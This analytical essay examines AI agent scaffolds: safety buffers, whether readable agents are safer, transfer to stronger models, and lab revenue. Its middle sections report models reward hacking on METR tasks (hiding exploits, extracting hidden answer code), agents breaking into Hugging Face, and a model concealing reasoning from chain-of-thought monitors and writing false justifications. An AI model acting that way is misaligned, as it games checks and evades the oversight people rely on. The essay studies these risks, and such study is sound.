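The leading companies' frameworks acknowledge that ordinary tests can underestimate a model's abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for tests that approximate what a capable attacker could achieve, using the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the tests should also account for fine-tuning. The framework treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound and provides for reassessment when new techniques or a significant change in deployment make an earlier result unreliable. In August 2026, after the Hugging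 Face attack, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so these details may change.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise provides for testing models with suitable scaffolds. It sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level to warn that a model may reach that level before the next test. This is a form of safety buffer, though the framework doesn't prescribe a general value of g.

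Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. It used calendar time because Anthropic had no better way to measure the effect of those improvements. The version that took effect in February 2026 relies more on periodic Risk Reports, which cover the overall risk from Anthropic's models. These reports can take new scaffolds into account, but they leave Anthropic more discretion than a fixed trigger for new tests.

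European Union law requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice, which calls for elicitation that matches what realistic attackers could do, including their scaffolds and tools. The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for inadequate elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. Companies have to update their reports when a material change undermines their earlier conclusions, and at least every six months for their most capable models on the market.

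The EU rules are less strict for people who modify someone else's model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Cursor's additional training for Composer 2.5 would probably exceed that threshold easily, but the invoicing firm's light fine-tuning would not. A new scaffold uses no training computation, so it could make a model much more capable without reaching the threshold.

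Davidson and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that regulators can find large training runs by monitoring access to large numbers of chips, but can't use this method to find enhancements that need little computing power. The original developer may have to reassess its model when it learns of a new scaffold, but the scaffold's author has no duty to test the model for dangerous abilities.

### When a buffer is enough

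A buffer works best for a model that the developer hosts and keeps monitoring. If enhancements brought a tenfold gain each year, a developer that retested every six months and could restrict the model immediately would need only about a 3.2-fold buffer, because it could respond before further gains accumulated. Davidson and colleagues point out that monitoring how customers use a model can also reduce the need for a large buffer. This depends on the developer noticing new techniques and being willing to restrict a product that earns money.

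If a developer publishes a model's weights, the buffer has to cover every improvement people might make for as long as the model remains useful. At the same rate of progress, the buffer would have to be 100 to cover two years and 1,000 to cover three. Many useful models would exceed the resulting limit on the day of release. A developer can refuse to publish the weights, or accept some risk in return for the benefits of openness, but it can't withdraw published weights if later tests reveal dangerous abilities.

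A buffer also works only if testers can see the ability beginning to develop. If a model scores zero with a small budget, dividing the danger level by g won't reveal what it could do with a larger budget. Partial results, such as the number of steps completed on a cyber range, can sometimes give an earlier warning. Coordination among hundreds of agents is harder to allow for, because a test of a single agent may show no sign of it.

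The danger level, D, can change. Anthropic expects AI to favour defenders in the long run because they can use it to fix flaws before releasing software, but thinks attackers could have the advantage in the short term. If defenders fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them, a given cyber ability becomes less dangerous and D rises. Software owners still have to install the fixes, though. An attacker can use a better scaffold immediately, while a hospital or water company may take months to update its systems.

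## Is a weaker model in a scaffold safer than a stronger model?

Better scaffolds can expose dangerous abilities, but some researchers think they are the safer way to build capable AI. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher on Ought's board, argued in 2023 that at any given level of ability, people are safer relying on agents built from readable steps than on larger models. He did not claim that adding a scaffold to a model makes it safer, since that also makes the system more capable.

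### The case for readable steps

Suppose the invoicing firm could either buy a large model that rewrites its billing code in one go or get the same quality from a smaller model in a scaffold. The scaffold makes the smaller model write a plan, change one function at a time and explain each change. Everything passed between steps is in English or code, so a person or another model can reject a bad step before the scaffold carries it out.

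Christiano also thought that smaller models would be less able to deceive people. One fear about powerful AI is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because that serves some other goal it has acquired. He expected this to become more likely as developers train more complex networks end to end, adjusting the whole network according to its final results. If the scaffold handles more of the task, the network can be simpler.

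Christiano also expected less reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success, as when a coding agent alters the tests instead of fixing the bug. Developers who use RL have to turn a goal into a score, and the score may have loopholes. A user of Auto-GPT states the goal in words, and the model takes steps that people who understood the goal would approve of. He wrote that agents like Auto-GPT might reach human-level usefulness before any serious reward hacking appeared.

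Several visible steps also give a reviewer several chances to stop a harmful plan. If the plan needs five steps and the reviewer has a 50% chance of catching each, all five get through about 3% of the time, compared with 50% for a plan with one step. This assumes the reviewer's mistakes are independent. The extra chances help little if one blind spot covers all five steps.

Christiano was defending the publication of information about what agents can do, partly with a separate argument that using up an overhang early slows progress later. He did not recommend speeding up agents to improve safety, because companies would look for the same improvements anyway.

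### Two related proposals

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a more ambitious case in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They use "language agent" to mean a language model in a scaffold that stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. One of their examples is a simulated town whose inhabitants each keep a written record of what they observe. Every day the model picks out the important memories and writes a plan. One character decides to run for local office and spends the day asking for votes.

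Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast language agents with agents trained by reinforcement learning. In one experiment, researchers who wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with scarce keys kept collecting keys when it had plenty. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent would avoid both mistakes because it can understand an instruction in English and tell a means from an end. They add that people could read its stored plans and shut it down if it began to seek power.

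To illustrate the size of the benefit, they start from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimates of the risk that people lose control of AGI, if someone builds it:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%.

The risk estimate is the product of the probabilities that (1) safe AGI is much harder to build than AGI that seeks power, (2) some systems then do seek power, (3) they permanently disempower humanity, and (4) this counts as an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third probabilities by ten and the second by two, which lowers the risk to about 0.05%. With more modest reductions, they get 1.9%.

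All these reductions depend on the agent's text being a reliable guide to what it will do. If it isn't, they largely fail together. Let r be the probability that the text is reliable, and suppose the risk is 0.05% if it is and 10% if it isn't. The overall risk is then

0.05% × r + 10% × (1 − r).

This comes to about 1% if r is 0.9 and about 5% if r is 0.5, so confidence in the text matters much more than whether the best case is 0.05% or a few times higher.

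The argument also leaves out misuse. An agent that faithfully follows a readable plan will do so for a criminal too. Kirk-Giannini, replying to a critic, stressed that the argument is about people losing control of AGI.

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* sets a stricter standard. It calls for systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", built from components that people understand well enough to predict their limits. It calls computation that works for reasons nobody knows "Magic", and aims to use as little of it as possible. An ordinary scaffold doesn't reduce the Magic inside the language model. A later outline by Conjecture describes agents built on a general language model as part of the risky path, and proposes training models for specific, predictable tasks and using them sparingly. Conjecture's proposal supports using readable components, but it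 doesn't support putting just any existing model in a scaffold.

### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, objected that few developers would end up building the kind of agent Christiano described. Auto-GPT divided tasks into readable parts, but it did not really work, and Habryka knew of hardly any task on which this approach beat a good prompt. He expected developers to make better agents by training them end to end with RL in complicated environments. In the invoicing example, that would mean rewarding the model whenever the tests passed at the end of a run. Such training does not specifically reward working in steps that people can follow. Habryka considered this among the worst ways for AI to develop, and predicted that models' written reasoning would reflect their actual reasoning less faithfully as they grew more capable.

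Christiano replied that he had meant better scaffolding, not this kind of training, and revised his text to make that clearer. He also guessed that training agents end to end would make at most a marginal difference to their performance.

Habryka was right about where the field was going. Cursor's heavy spending on RL for Composer 2.5 suggests that the benefit is more than marginal. With Christiano's clarification, his argument still holds, but it applies to fewer cases. Most people who build a scaffold today use a model that its developer has already trained heavily with RL, and the model keeps whatever habits it learned in that training.

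### Reward hacking came early

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

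| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and development. Serious reward hacking therefore appeared while agents still fell short of people in important ways, which is the opposite of what Christiano expected. A month later, the problem spread beyond benchmarks when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find out how an evaluation scored them.

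Christiano assumed in his forecast that nobody would train the agents towards measurable goals, but developers did. METR doesn't trace the cheating to any one part of training, and it thinks the scaffold's prompts and the wording of tasks also influence how often a model cheats. The failed forecast is therefore evidence mainly against his view of how developers would build agents, and less against his view of what makes an agent safe. But ReAct is a simple, readable loop in which the model receives its goal in plain language. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected an agent built this way to pursue the goal as intended, and GPT-5.6 Sol often didn't.

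A scaffold can also create its own reward hacking. In the 2023 discussion, a commenter pointed out that if one model proposes actions and another scores them, the proposer may come to favour actions that fool the scorer. METR's Triframe has this structure, with actors and raters.

### Can people still read the reasoning?

METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI's methods had caught it. METR partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering or acting. Penalising bad intentions in that text could teach a model to stop writing them down. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

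*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) called monitoring a model's written reasoning promising but possibly fragile. Such monitoring still looked fairly robust in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at changing their reasoning on request, which makes it hard for them to hide anything in it. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra was much better at changing its reasoning on request. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra followed instructions to do so in 60.9% of cases when the reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%.

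OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. It was also less likely to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought. METR had warned about a similar combination, because fewer flags could mean better behaviour, better concealment or both.

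OpenAI points out that its evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card as reporting a decline in the standard tests too, which don't encourage the model to hide anything. In some of its successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning, only commands to tools. A scaffold still records those commands, so a reviewer can see what the agent did but has to guess why.

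Reading the reasoning can mislead the reviewer. In an AISI test described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a later version of Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has published the number of records or an explanation for the difference. Other studies have found that seeing the reasoning helps. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, in which case a second model adds less protection than the five-step calculation suggests.

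Exame also describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a planted hint. The models often wrote false justifications and didn't mention the hint. This is the danger Habryka had in mind, since the reward depended on the answer, whether or not the text explained it.

Some of the decline comes from the design of the network. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, explains that part of Astra passes its results through the same layers several times without producing any text in between. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited this technique to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring could become harder for reasons unrelated to the design.

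OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives some of those reasons. Base models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without written reasoning. RL and training on text written by models can make it easier for a model to control its chain of thought. OpenAI calls both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

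The effect of RL supports Habryka's prediction in the 2023 exchange, while the effect of stronger base models supports Christiano's preference for weaker ones, which have to write down more of their reasoning. Christiano had also acknowledged that written reasoning on a question of fixed difficulty would become less faithful once models could answer it immediately. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and it thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

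### Could readable systems compete?

The argument still has force for a scaffold built around a modest model that its developer has not trained end to end for results. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini similarly suggest keeping a model like GPT-4 for the reasoning and improving the agent's memory, speed and tools. Such a model has had less training that rewards gaming a score, and it can do less without writing its reasoning down. But the evidence is indirect. A proper test would match a weak model in an elaborate scaffold with a strong model in a simple one, so that both solved the same share of tasks, then compare how often each cheated and how often the same monitor detected it.

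Even an older model's stated reasoning isn't fully reliable. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a finding that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes justified answers without mentioning a bias in the prompt that had influenced them. They dismiss the worry partly because they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. But in 2025 Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also assume that the model inside an agent would not know it was driving one. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about being in an evaluation, so that assumption is no longer safe for recent models.

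The people who proposed readable systems doubted that these could always perform as well as less readable ones. Conjecture calls its approach a slower path to AGI. It compares that approach to Deep Blue, a chess computer that needed a lot of specialised human work, and the faster path to AlphaZero, which was simpler and far stronger. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that investment will move to RL agents if those perform better. Christiano guessed that written reasoning alone would not be competitive enough. He wanted to train the model on the results of that reasoning, and to reward it for steps that an overseer approves of, not for outcomes. This keeps some of the protection but moves ability out of the readable scaffold and into the network.

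A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger model that reasons briefly, according to an earlier OpenAI finding reported by Inc. Russia, a business news site. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power. By contrast, Kahn cites studies in which designs like Astra's matched standard models with 50% to 90% less computing power, so a company that kept to the standard design would need two to ten times as much for the same result.

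The invoicing firm might accept that extra cost, because its tasks are narrow and its programmers want to check each change anyway. A company selling a general agent to millions of customers would find the cost much harder to accept. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

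## Do agent frameworks carry over to stronger models?

A company that builds its system around a modest model can usually replace that model later. If the invoicing firm's scaffold accepts any language model, the firm can switch to a stronger one the day it is released. Work that didn't extend the frontier when it was done could then make a later frontier system more capable.

A scaffold built for one model could carry over to a stronger one in three ways. It may directly raise the new model's performance. The new model's developer may have trained it inside such a scaffold, or on records of people using one, so that its weights already contain some of the gain. Or the scaffold may add nothing to the new model's ability but let people start using the model sooner, because the tools, connections and permissions are already in place.

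### Putting a new model into an old scaffold

Old scaffolds work with new models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that *Terminus 2*, a scaffold for work in a terminal, solved 35.2% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with GPT-5, 54.0% with GPT-5.2 and 64.7% with GPT-5.3-Codex. But these gains come mostly from the models, and the scaffold makes later systems more capable only if it keeps adding something that a simpler scaffold would not.

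One widely quoted comparison seems to show that scaffolds add less and less as models get stronger, but it mixes model versions. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 tasks from SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% across six scaffolds, while Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6% across three. The 73.2% belongs to Opus 4, and the other two scores, which differ by less than a point, belong to Opus 4.5. The 33.6% entry is dated June 2024, whereas the other Claude 3.5 Sonnet entries use the October 2024 version wherever they specify one. Without that entry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's range is 49.0% to 53.6%, about as narrow as the range for the two Opus models together.

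Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, make a fairer comparison by measuring how much each scaffold adds to mini-SWE-agent's score with the same model. The gains in points still shrink, but part of the decline has a simple cause. A stronger model fails less often, which leaves a scaffold fewer failures to correct. If s is the success rate with mini-SWE-agent and s′ the rate with a fuller scaffold, the fuller scaffold removes a share of the failures equal to

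(s′ − s) / (1 − s).

The table applies this formula to their figures. The scaffold in the last row gives the model a terminal and file-editing tools.

| Scaffold | Gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4 | Failures removed with 3.7 | Failures removed with 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 13.6 points | 5.5 points | 29% | 16% |
| SWE-agent | 9.6 points | 4.1 points | 20% | 12% |
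| Terminal and editing tools | 10.4 points | 7.5 points | 22% | 21% |

OpenHands and SWE-agent became less useful to the newer model. The scaffold with the terminal and editing tools also appears to help less, but nearly all of that decline is because there were fewer failures to remove. It removed almost the same share of them as before. With the stronger Opus 4, it removed 17% of failures.

Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, using OpenCode, a full-featured open-source coding agent. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6 points (18 tasks) with Qwen3-Max, the weakest of five Qwen models, to 2.67 points (8 tasks) with Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. Chance could explain some of that drop. Among five DeepSeek models, OpenCode barely helped the weakest, helped the middle ones more, and made almost no difference to the strongest, which scored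 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent. One explanation is that weak models can't make use of a complicated scaffold and strong ones don't need it.

### When stronger models gain more

Fixing a bug in existing software usually follows a familiar routine and changes only a few files, whereas ProgramBench requires a model to write a whole program from scratch that behaves like an existing one. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern on ProgramBench. In a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. On the full set of 200, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5. They found a similar turning point in both model families on GitTaskBench, a set of 54 varied tasks that involve using existing code repositories.

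A scaffold that looks useless today may therefore start to help when a better model arrives. This matters for the safety argument because a developer who tests such a scaffold with current models would conclude that it adds no capability. This also suggests that the shrinking gains on SWE-bench reflect the type of task as much as the strength of the model. Hu and colleagues add that developers may have trained their models specifically for such bug-fixing tasks.

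Results from Terminal-Bench 2.0 also count against a general decline in the effect of scaffolds as models get stronger. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that, among 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 13.6 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the stronger models, ranged from 59.4% to 80.2%. These are public submissions with different prompts and budgets, so the scaffold's design may not explain the whole gap, but they do show that a strong model can still perform very differently in different systems.

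Even simple scaffolding can still help stronger models. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compared a general agent built on Codex with a scaffold made for the ARC-AGI-3 games. The specialised scaffold organised the work by level and attempt and restarted lost games automatically, but gave the model no extra rules or solutions. It still did better than the general agent, including with GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding only the automatic restarts to the general agent closed about 34–60% of the gap, although the agent's instructions had already explained when to restart. Rodionov did not hold computation constant, so some of the gain may come from the model doing more work.

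### From a weak model to a strong one

The best test of transfer is to build a scaffold for a weak model and then use it unchanged with stronger ones. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Harness-Zero*. Over three rounds, they had Kimi K3 examine the failures of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and improve that model's scaffold. They then gave the same scaffold to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows each model's success rate with a minimal scaffold and with the improved one.

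| Task | Qwen3.5-9B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing spreadsheets | 31.0% → 39.0% | 76.0% → 77.0% | 83.0% → 84.0% |
| Operating simulated apps (AppWorld) | 26.8% → 48.2% | 75.0% → 91.1% | 96.4% → 94.6% |
| Finding the ingredients for a chemical reaction | 12.0% → 38.0% | 31.0% → 56.0% | 50.0% → 66.0% |

The average gain falls from about 18 points for the small model to 14 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's loss on AppWorld is one scenario out of 56. In chemistry, the scaffold supplied knowledge about reactions and a tool for checking proposed molecules, and even the strongest model gained 16 points. For spreadsheets, it mostly supplied good practices, such as inspecting a file before changing it. The stronger models gained almost nothing from these, presumably because they already followed them.

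Scaffolds can also carry over to weaker models. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSaddler*, tuned a scaffold with Opus 4.6 on GAIA2, a test in which agents do everyday tasks on a simulated smartphone. The scaffold raised Opus's success rate by 9.0 points, and the same scaffold raised the weaker Haiku 4.5's by 5.6. A firm can therefore tune a scaffold with an expensive model and keep some of the benefit when it switches to a cheaper one. The result gives little evidence about how the scaffold would perform with a successor to Opus.

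### How training takes over the scaffold's work

Early scaffolds for machine learning engineering ran the model's code, returned the errors, kept track of earlier attempts and decided which one to improve next, because the model could only write text. Developers have since trained models to do much of this themselves in a terminal.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested how much of the older agent scaffolding still helps. They used MLE-bench, a set of past data science competitions, and gave each system 24 hours on the same hardware in the main comparisons. Giving the model direct access to files and a terminal helped by far the most. Once the model had that access, various methods of searching through possible solutions performed about equally well, and neither helper agents nor running several agents in parallel helped significantly.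 Their simplest system runs one long session and prompts the model to continue whenever it stops. With the open-weight model GLM 5.2, it won a medal in 62.5% of the competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best published scaffold they tested.

None of the four published scaffolds did significantly better than the single session with any frontier model tested. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one older scaffold was ahead on average, but the margins of error overlapped. Brilliantov and colleagues also cite a study of 35 releases of software engineering scaffolds, which found no significant improvement on SWE-bench when the model stayed the same.

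They conclude that post-training for coding agents has replaced hand-designed scaffolding. Their records of the runs support this, showing that the model tried a range of approaches early on, reused its earlier code and concentrated on small improvements towards the end, without a program directing it to. But they did not compare the same model before and after such training, so better pre-training could account for some of the change. The published scaffolds also kept an advantage in model cost, which was about $2 per run in one of them and about $12 in the single session. The single session cost more because it repeatedly sent its whole history back to the model. Hardware cost more than either, so the difference would matter most for tasks that need little other computing.

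A scaffold that lets an agent edit code and run tests can also serve as an RL environment for this training, with the test results as the reward. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* describes a shift towards this kind of training, in which models learn to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors. It predicts that scaffolds will still handle other tasks, such as storing the agent's progress and enforcing limits on what the agent can do.

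What a model learns in one scaffold doesn't always help it in another. Ye and colleagues mention a study of coding agents in which changing the scaffold at test time affected performance more than changing the training method. Training across several scaffolds did not improve the model's performance in a minimal scaffold that was not used in training.

### Distilling a scaffold into the weights

*Harness-Zero* aims to get around this problem by making Qwen3.5-9B behave as if it still had the improved scaffold when it has only a terminal. This is difficult because the scaffold has special tools, and a model trained on records of their use may try to call them when they are no longer available.

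The student model therefore works in the minimal scaffold throughout. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviews each of the student's actions before it takes effect, using guidance adapted from the improved scaffold. The reviewer either accepts the action or makes the smallest correction it can, using only what the student has available. For instance, if the student is about to submit a spreadsheet without checking it, the reviewer can substitute a command that checks the file. Ye and colleagues collected 1,269 of these runs and fine-tuned the student on the accepted and corrected actions. They excluded the reviewer's private comments from the training data.

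After training, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 44.3% in the minimal scaffold, up from 23.3% and slightly above the untrained model's 41.7% with the improved scaffold. It also used 27% to 87% fewer input tokens per task, because it no longer needed the improved scaffold's long instructions. The trained model did better than the untrained model with the improved scaffold on spreadsheets and AppWorld, but worse in chemistry, where it scored 30% against 38%. Working habits were evidently easier to move into the weights than specialised knowledge and checking tools.

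GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger than the student, so the improvement might come simply from imitating a better model. Ye and colleagues tested this on the chemistry tasks by changing the source of the training data. The untrained student scored 12%.

| Training data | Student's score in the minimal scaffold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol's own runs in the minimal scaffold | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's own runs in the improved scaffold | 3% |
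| Student's runs, reviewed without guidance | 11% |
| Student's runs, reviewed by a model that knew the answers | 15% |
| Student's runs, reviewed with guidance from the scaffold | 30% |

The student trained on runs from the improved scaffold kept calling tools it no longer had. When the reviewer knew the answers, 98.6% of the training runs succeeded, but the student learned little from them. So the scaffold's guidance contributed something that neither a stronger teacher nor correct answers could replace.

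This experiment did not move the frontier, since the student remained far weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol. Another result is more relevant to frontier developers. When Ye and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review its own actions with the scaffold's guidance, its average over the three kinds of task rose from about 76% to 84% without any training. A developer could record such runs and train the model on them, with no need for a stronger teacher. The study did not test this, so it is unknown how much of the gain the trained model would keep, but Ye and colleagues expect a cycle in which "better models build better harnesses" and training builds the gains into the weights.

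### Training on what users do

A working product generates data for this kind of training every day. When a programmer accepts a suggested change, rewrites it or undoes it an hour later, the product's developer learns something about how good the suggestion was. Cursor already uses its customers' interactions to train Composer.

Frontier developers have also sought such data. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, including those in Claude Code. It said this would help future models improve at skills such as coding and reasoning. The change did not cover business customers or companies that build on its models through its API.

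The contract therefore partly determines whether an application helps advance the frontier in this way. Under terms like these, a programmer who uses a personal account and agrees to share data contributes to the next model, while the invoicing firm with a business account does not. A company like Cursor contributes mainly to its own models. Composer 2.5's scores suggest that this may not extend the frontier, but the company's models could still catch up.

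The amount of data is also a poor guide to its value. Ye and colleagues nearly doubled a small model's average score with only about 1,300 runs, and training on runs that succeeded more often did not necessarily improve it more. Millions of ordinary sessions could be less useful than a few in which an expert corrected the agent at the right moment. If so, the most valuable users to a model developer would be professionals who check the agent's work closely, such as the invoicing firm's programmers.

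### Tools and permissions that await the next model

A scaffold that adds nothing to a model's ability can still help people start using the model sooner. Before the invoicing firm can use an agent, it has to connect the agent to its code and test system, decide what the agent may change, and teach its staff to give it suitable tasks. Most of this work carries over when the firm changes models. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI applications to tools and data, make the connections easier to reuse.

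Suppose a firm takes four months to set up its first agent but only two weeks to test and adopt a new model. When a stronger model comes out, the firm can use it three and a half months earlier than a competitor setting up its first agent. The highest level of capability in wide use therefore rises faster after each release, although this doesn't affect when the model is trained.

There is little evidence on how quickly users switch to new models. Leaderboards show that developers try new models in existing scaffolds, but not when customers adopt them. The company records that He and colleagues used don't show this either. Even a product designed for easy switching may not be switched quickly. Penda's AI Consult was built this way, but it still ran on GPT-4o in the trial reported in 2026. Researchers and clinics both have good reason to be careful about changing models, since a trial needs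 to keep the model constant and a clinic has patients to protect.

Stored experience may also become more useful with a better model. In one of Rodionov's experiments, agents worked through seven practice mazes before attempting a target maze. Practice lowered scores with GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.6 Sol, practice raised scores at one reasoning setting and had smaller, mixed effects at the other. Similarly, a firm's records of earlier projects might help a new model even if they distracted its predecessor.

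Permissions are the most worrying thing that carries over. If a firm lets its agent change billing code without review because the old model proved reliable, the new one gets the same freedom before anyone knows how it behaves. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests shows that a newer model is not always better behaved. The firm's safeguards also carry over, including its tests, its logs and its rules about which actions need approval. A company that has already built these may be safer with a strong new model than one that rushes to adopt its first agent. But it would have to review the permissions with each new model, which would make switching somewhat slower.

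### A dilemma for people who build frameworks

Someone who builds a scaffold would like its benefits to last without making later systems more dangerous. These two aims conflict. Suppose the scaffold adds g points to the current model's performance, and each new generation of models keeps a fraction r of the previous gain. The gains over all later generations add up to

g × r / (1 − r).

OpenHands added 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.5 with Claude Sonnet 4, so r, the ratio of each generation's gain to the previous one's, is about 0.4. If that ratio held, all later generations together would gain only about two-thirds as much as the first. The scaffold would add little to the danger of later models, but its builder would soon have to make a new one. If r were 0.8, later generations together would gain four times as much as the first, and the scaffold would keep strengthening systems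 built around models that nobody has yet tested.

A low r isn't reassuring by itself, because a scaffold can become redundant in two ways. Model developers may find a better method on their own, so that the scaffold builder's work has no further effect. Or they may train the scaffold's methods into the model, so that its gains reach everyone who uses the model. Both would look the same in a comparison like that of Brilliantov and colleagues, where the old scaffold no longer beats a plain session.

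How responsible the builder is in the second case depends on what would have happened anyway. Large developers build their own scaffolds and training environments, and they had an obvious reason to teach models to use a terminal, so one more open-source framework probably made little difference. A new way of organising an agent's work, published with code and evidence that it helps, could save them more time.

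The dilemma is weaker for narrow tools. A library of invoicing rules may remain useful to every later model, since a model can't work out from general ability how one firm rounds its totals, and the library is almost useless to an attacker. A scaffold for finding software flaws may remain useful just as long, but a stronger model could use it for attacks as well as repairs. The builder of a narrow tool can therefore judge the danger from the tool's task. General frameworks are harder to judge because they improve the next model's performance on whatever task it is given. If the invoicing firm keeps its scaffold private and its data out of training, it influences later models mainly through the fees it pays to use them.

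## Does product revenue pay for larger models?

The invoicing firm's fees can help pay for a stronger model, but only through several steps. Useful products bring in revenue, and that revenue, along with the expectation of more, attracts investors. The laboratory spends its customers' and investors' money on computation, some of which trains stronger models. The evidence on these steps improved in October 2026, when Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, so many of the figures for it come from journalists' unnamed sources.

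### How much customers pay

Anthropic's revenue grew roughly tenfold in 2024 and again in 2025. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024, $4.59 billion for 2025 and $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, a pace of $68 billion a year.

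OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion, according to press reports of a presentation to investors. OpenAI usually cites its run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, puts the run rate at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. The November figure comes from unnamed sources, but OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, publicly gave a figure close to $50 billion for the end of September. A run rate of $70 billion had circulated that month. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) attributes the $20 billion difference to the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners.

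A company's operating costs equal its revenue plus its operating loss, and dividing revenue by those costs gives the share that customers cover. OpenAI's 2025 figures come from accounts it did not file publicly. Cape Fear Advisors states in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Ed Zitron reported the figures and the Financial Times verified them.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of operating costs covered by revenue |
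|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | 11% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | 96% |
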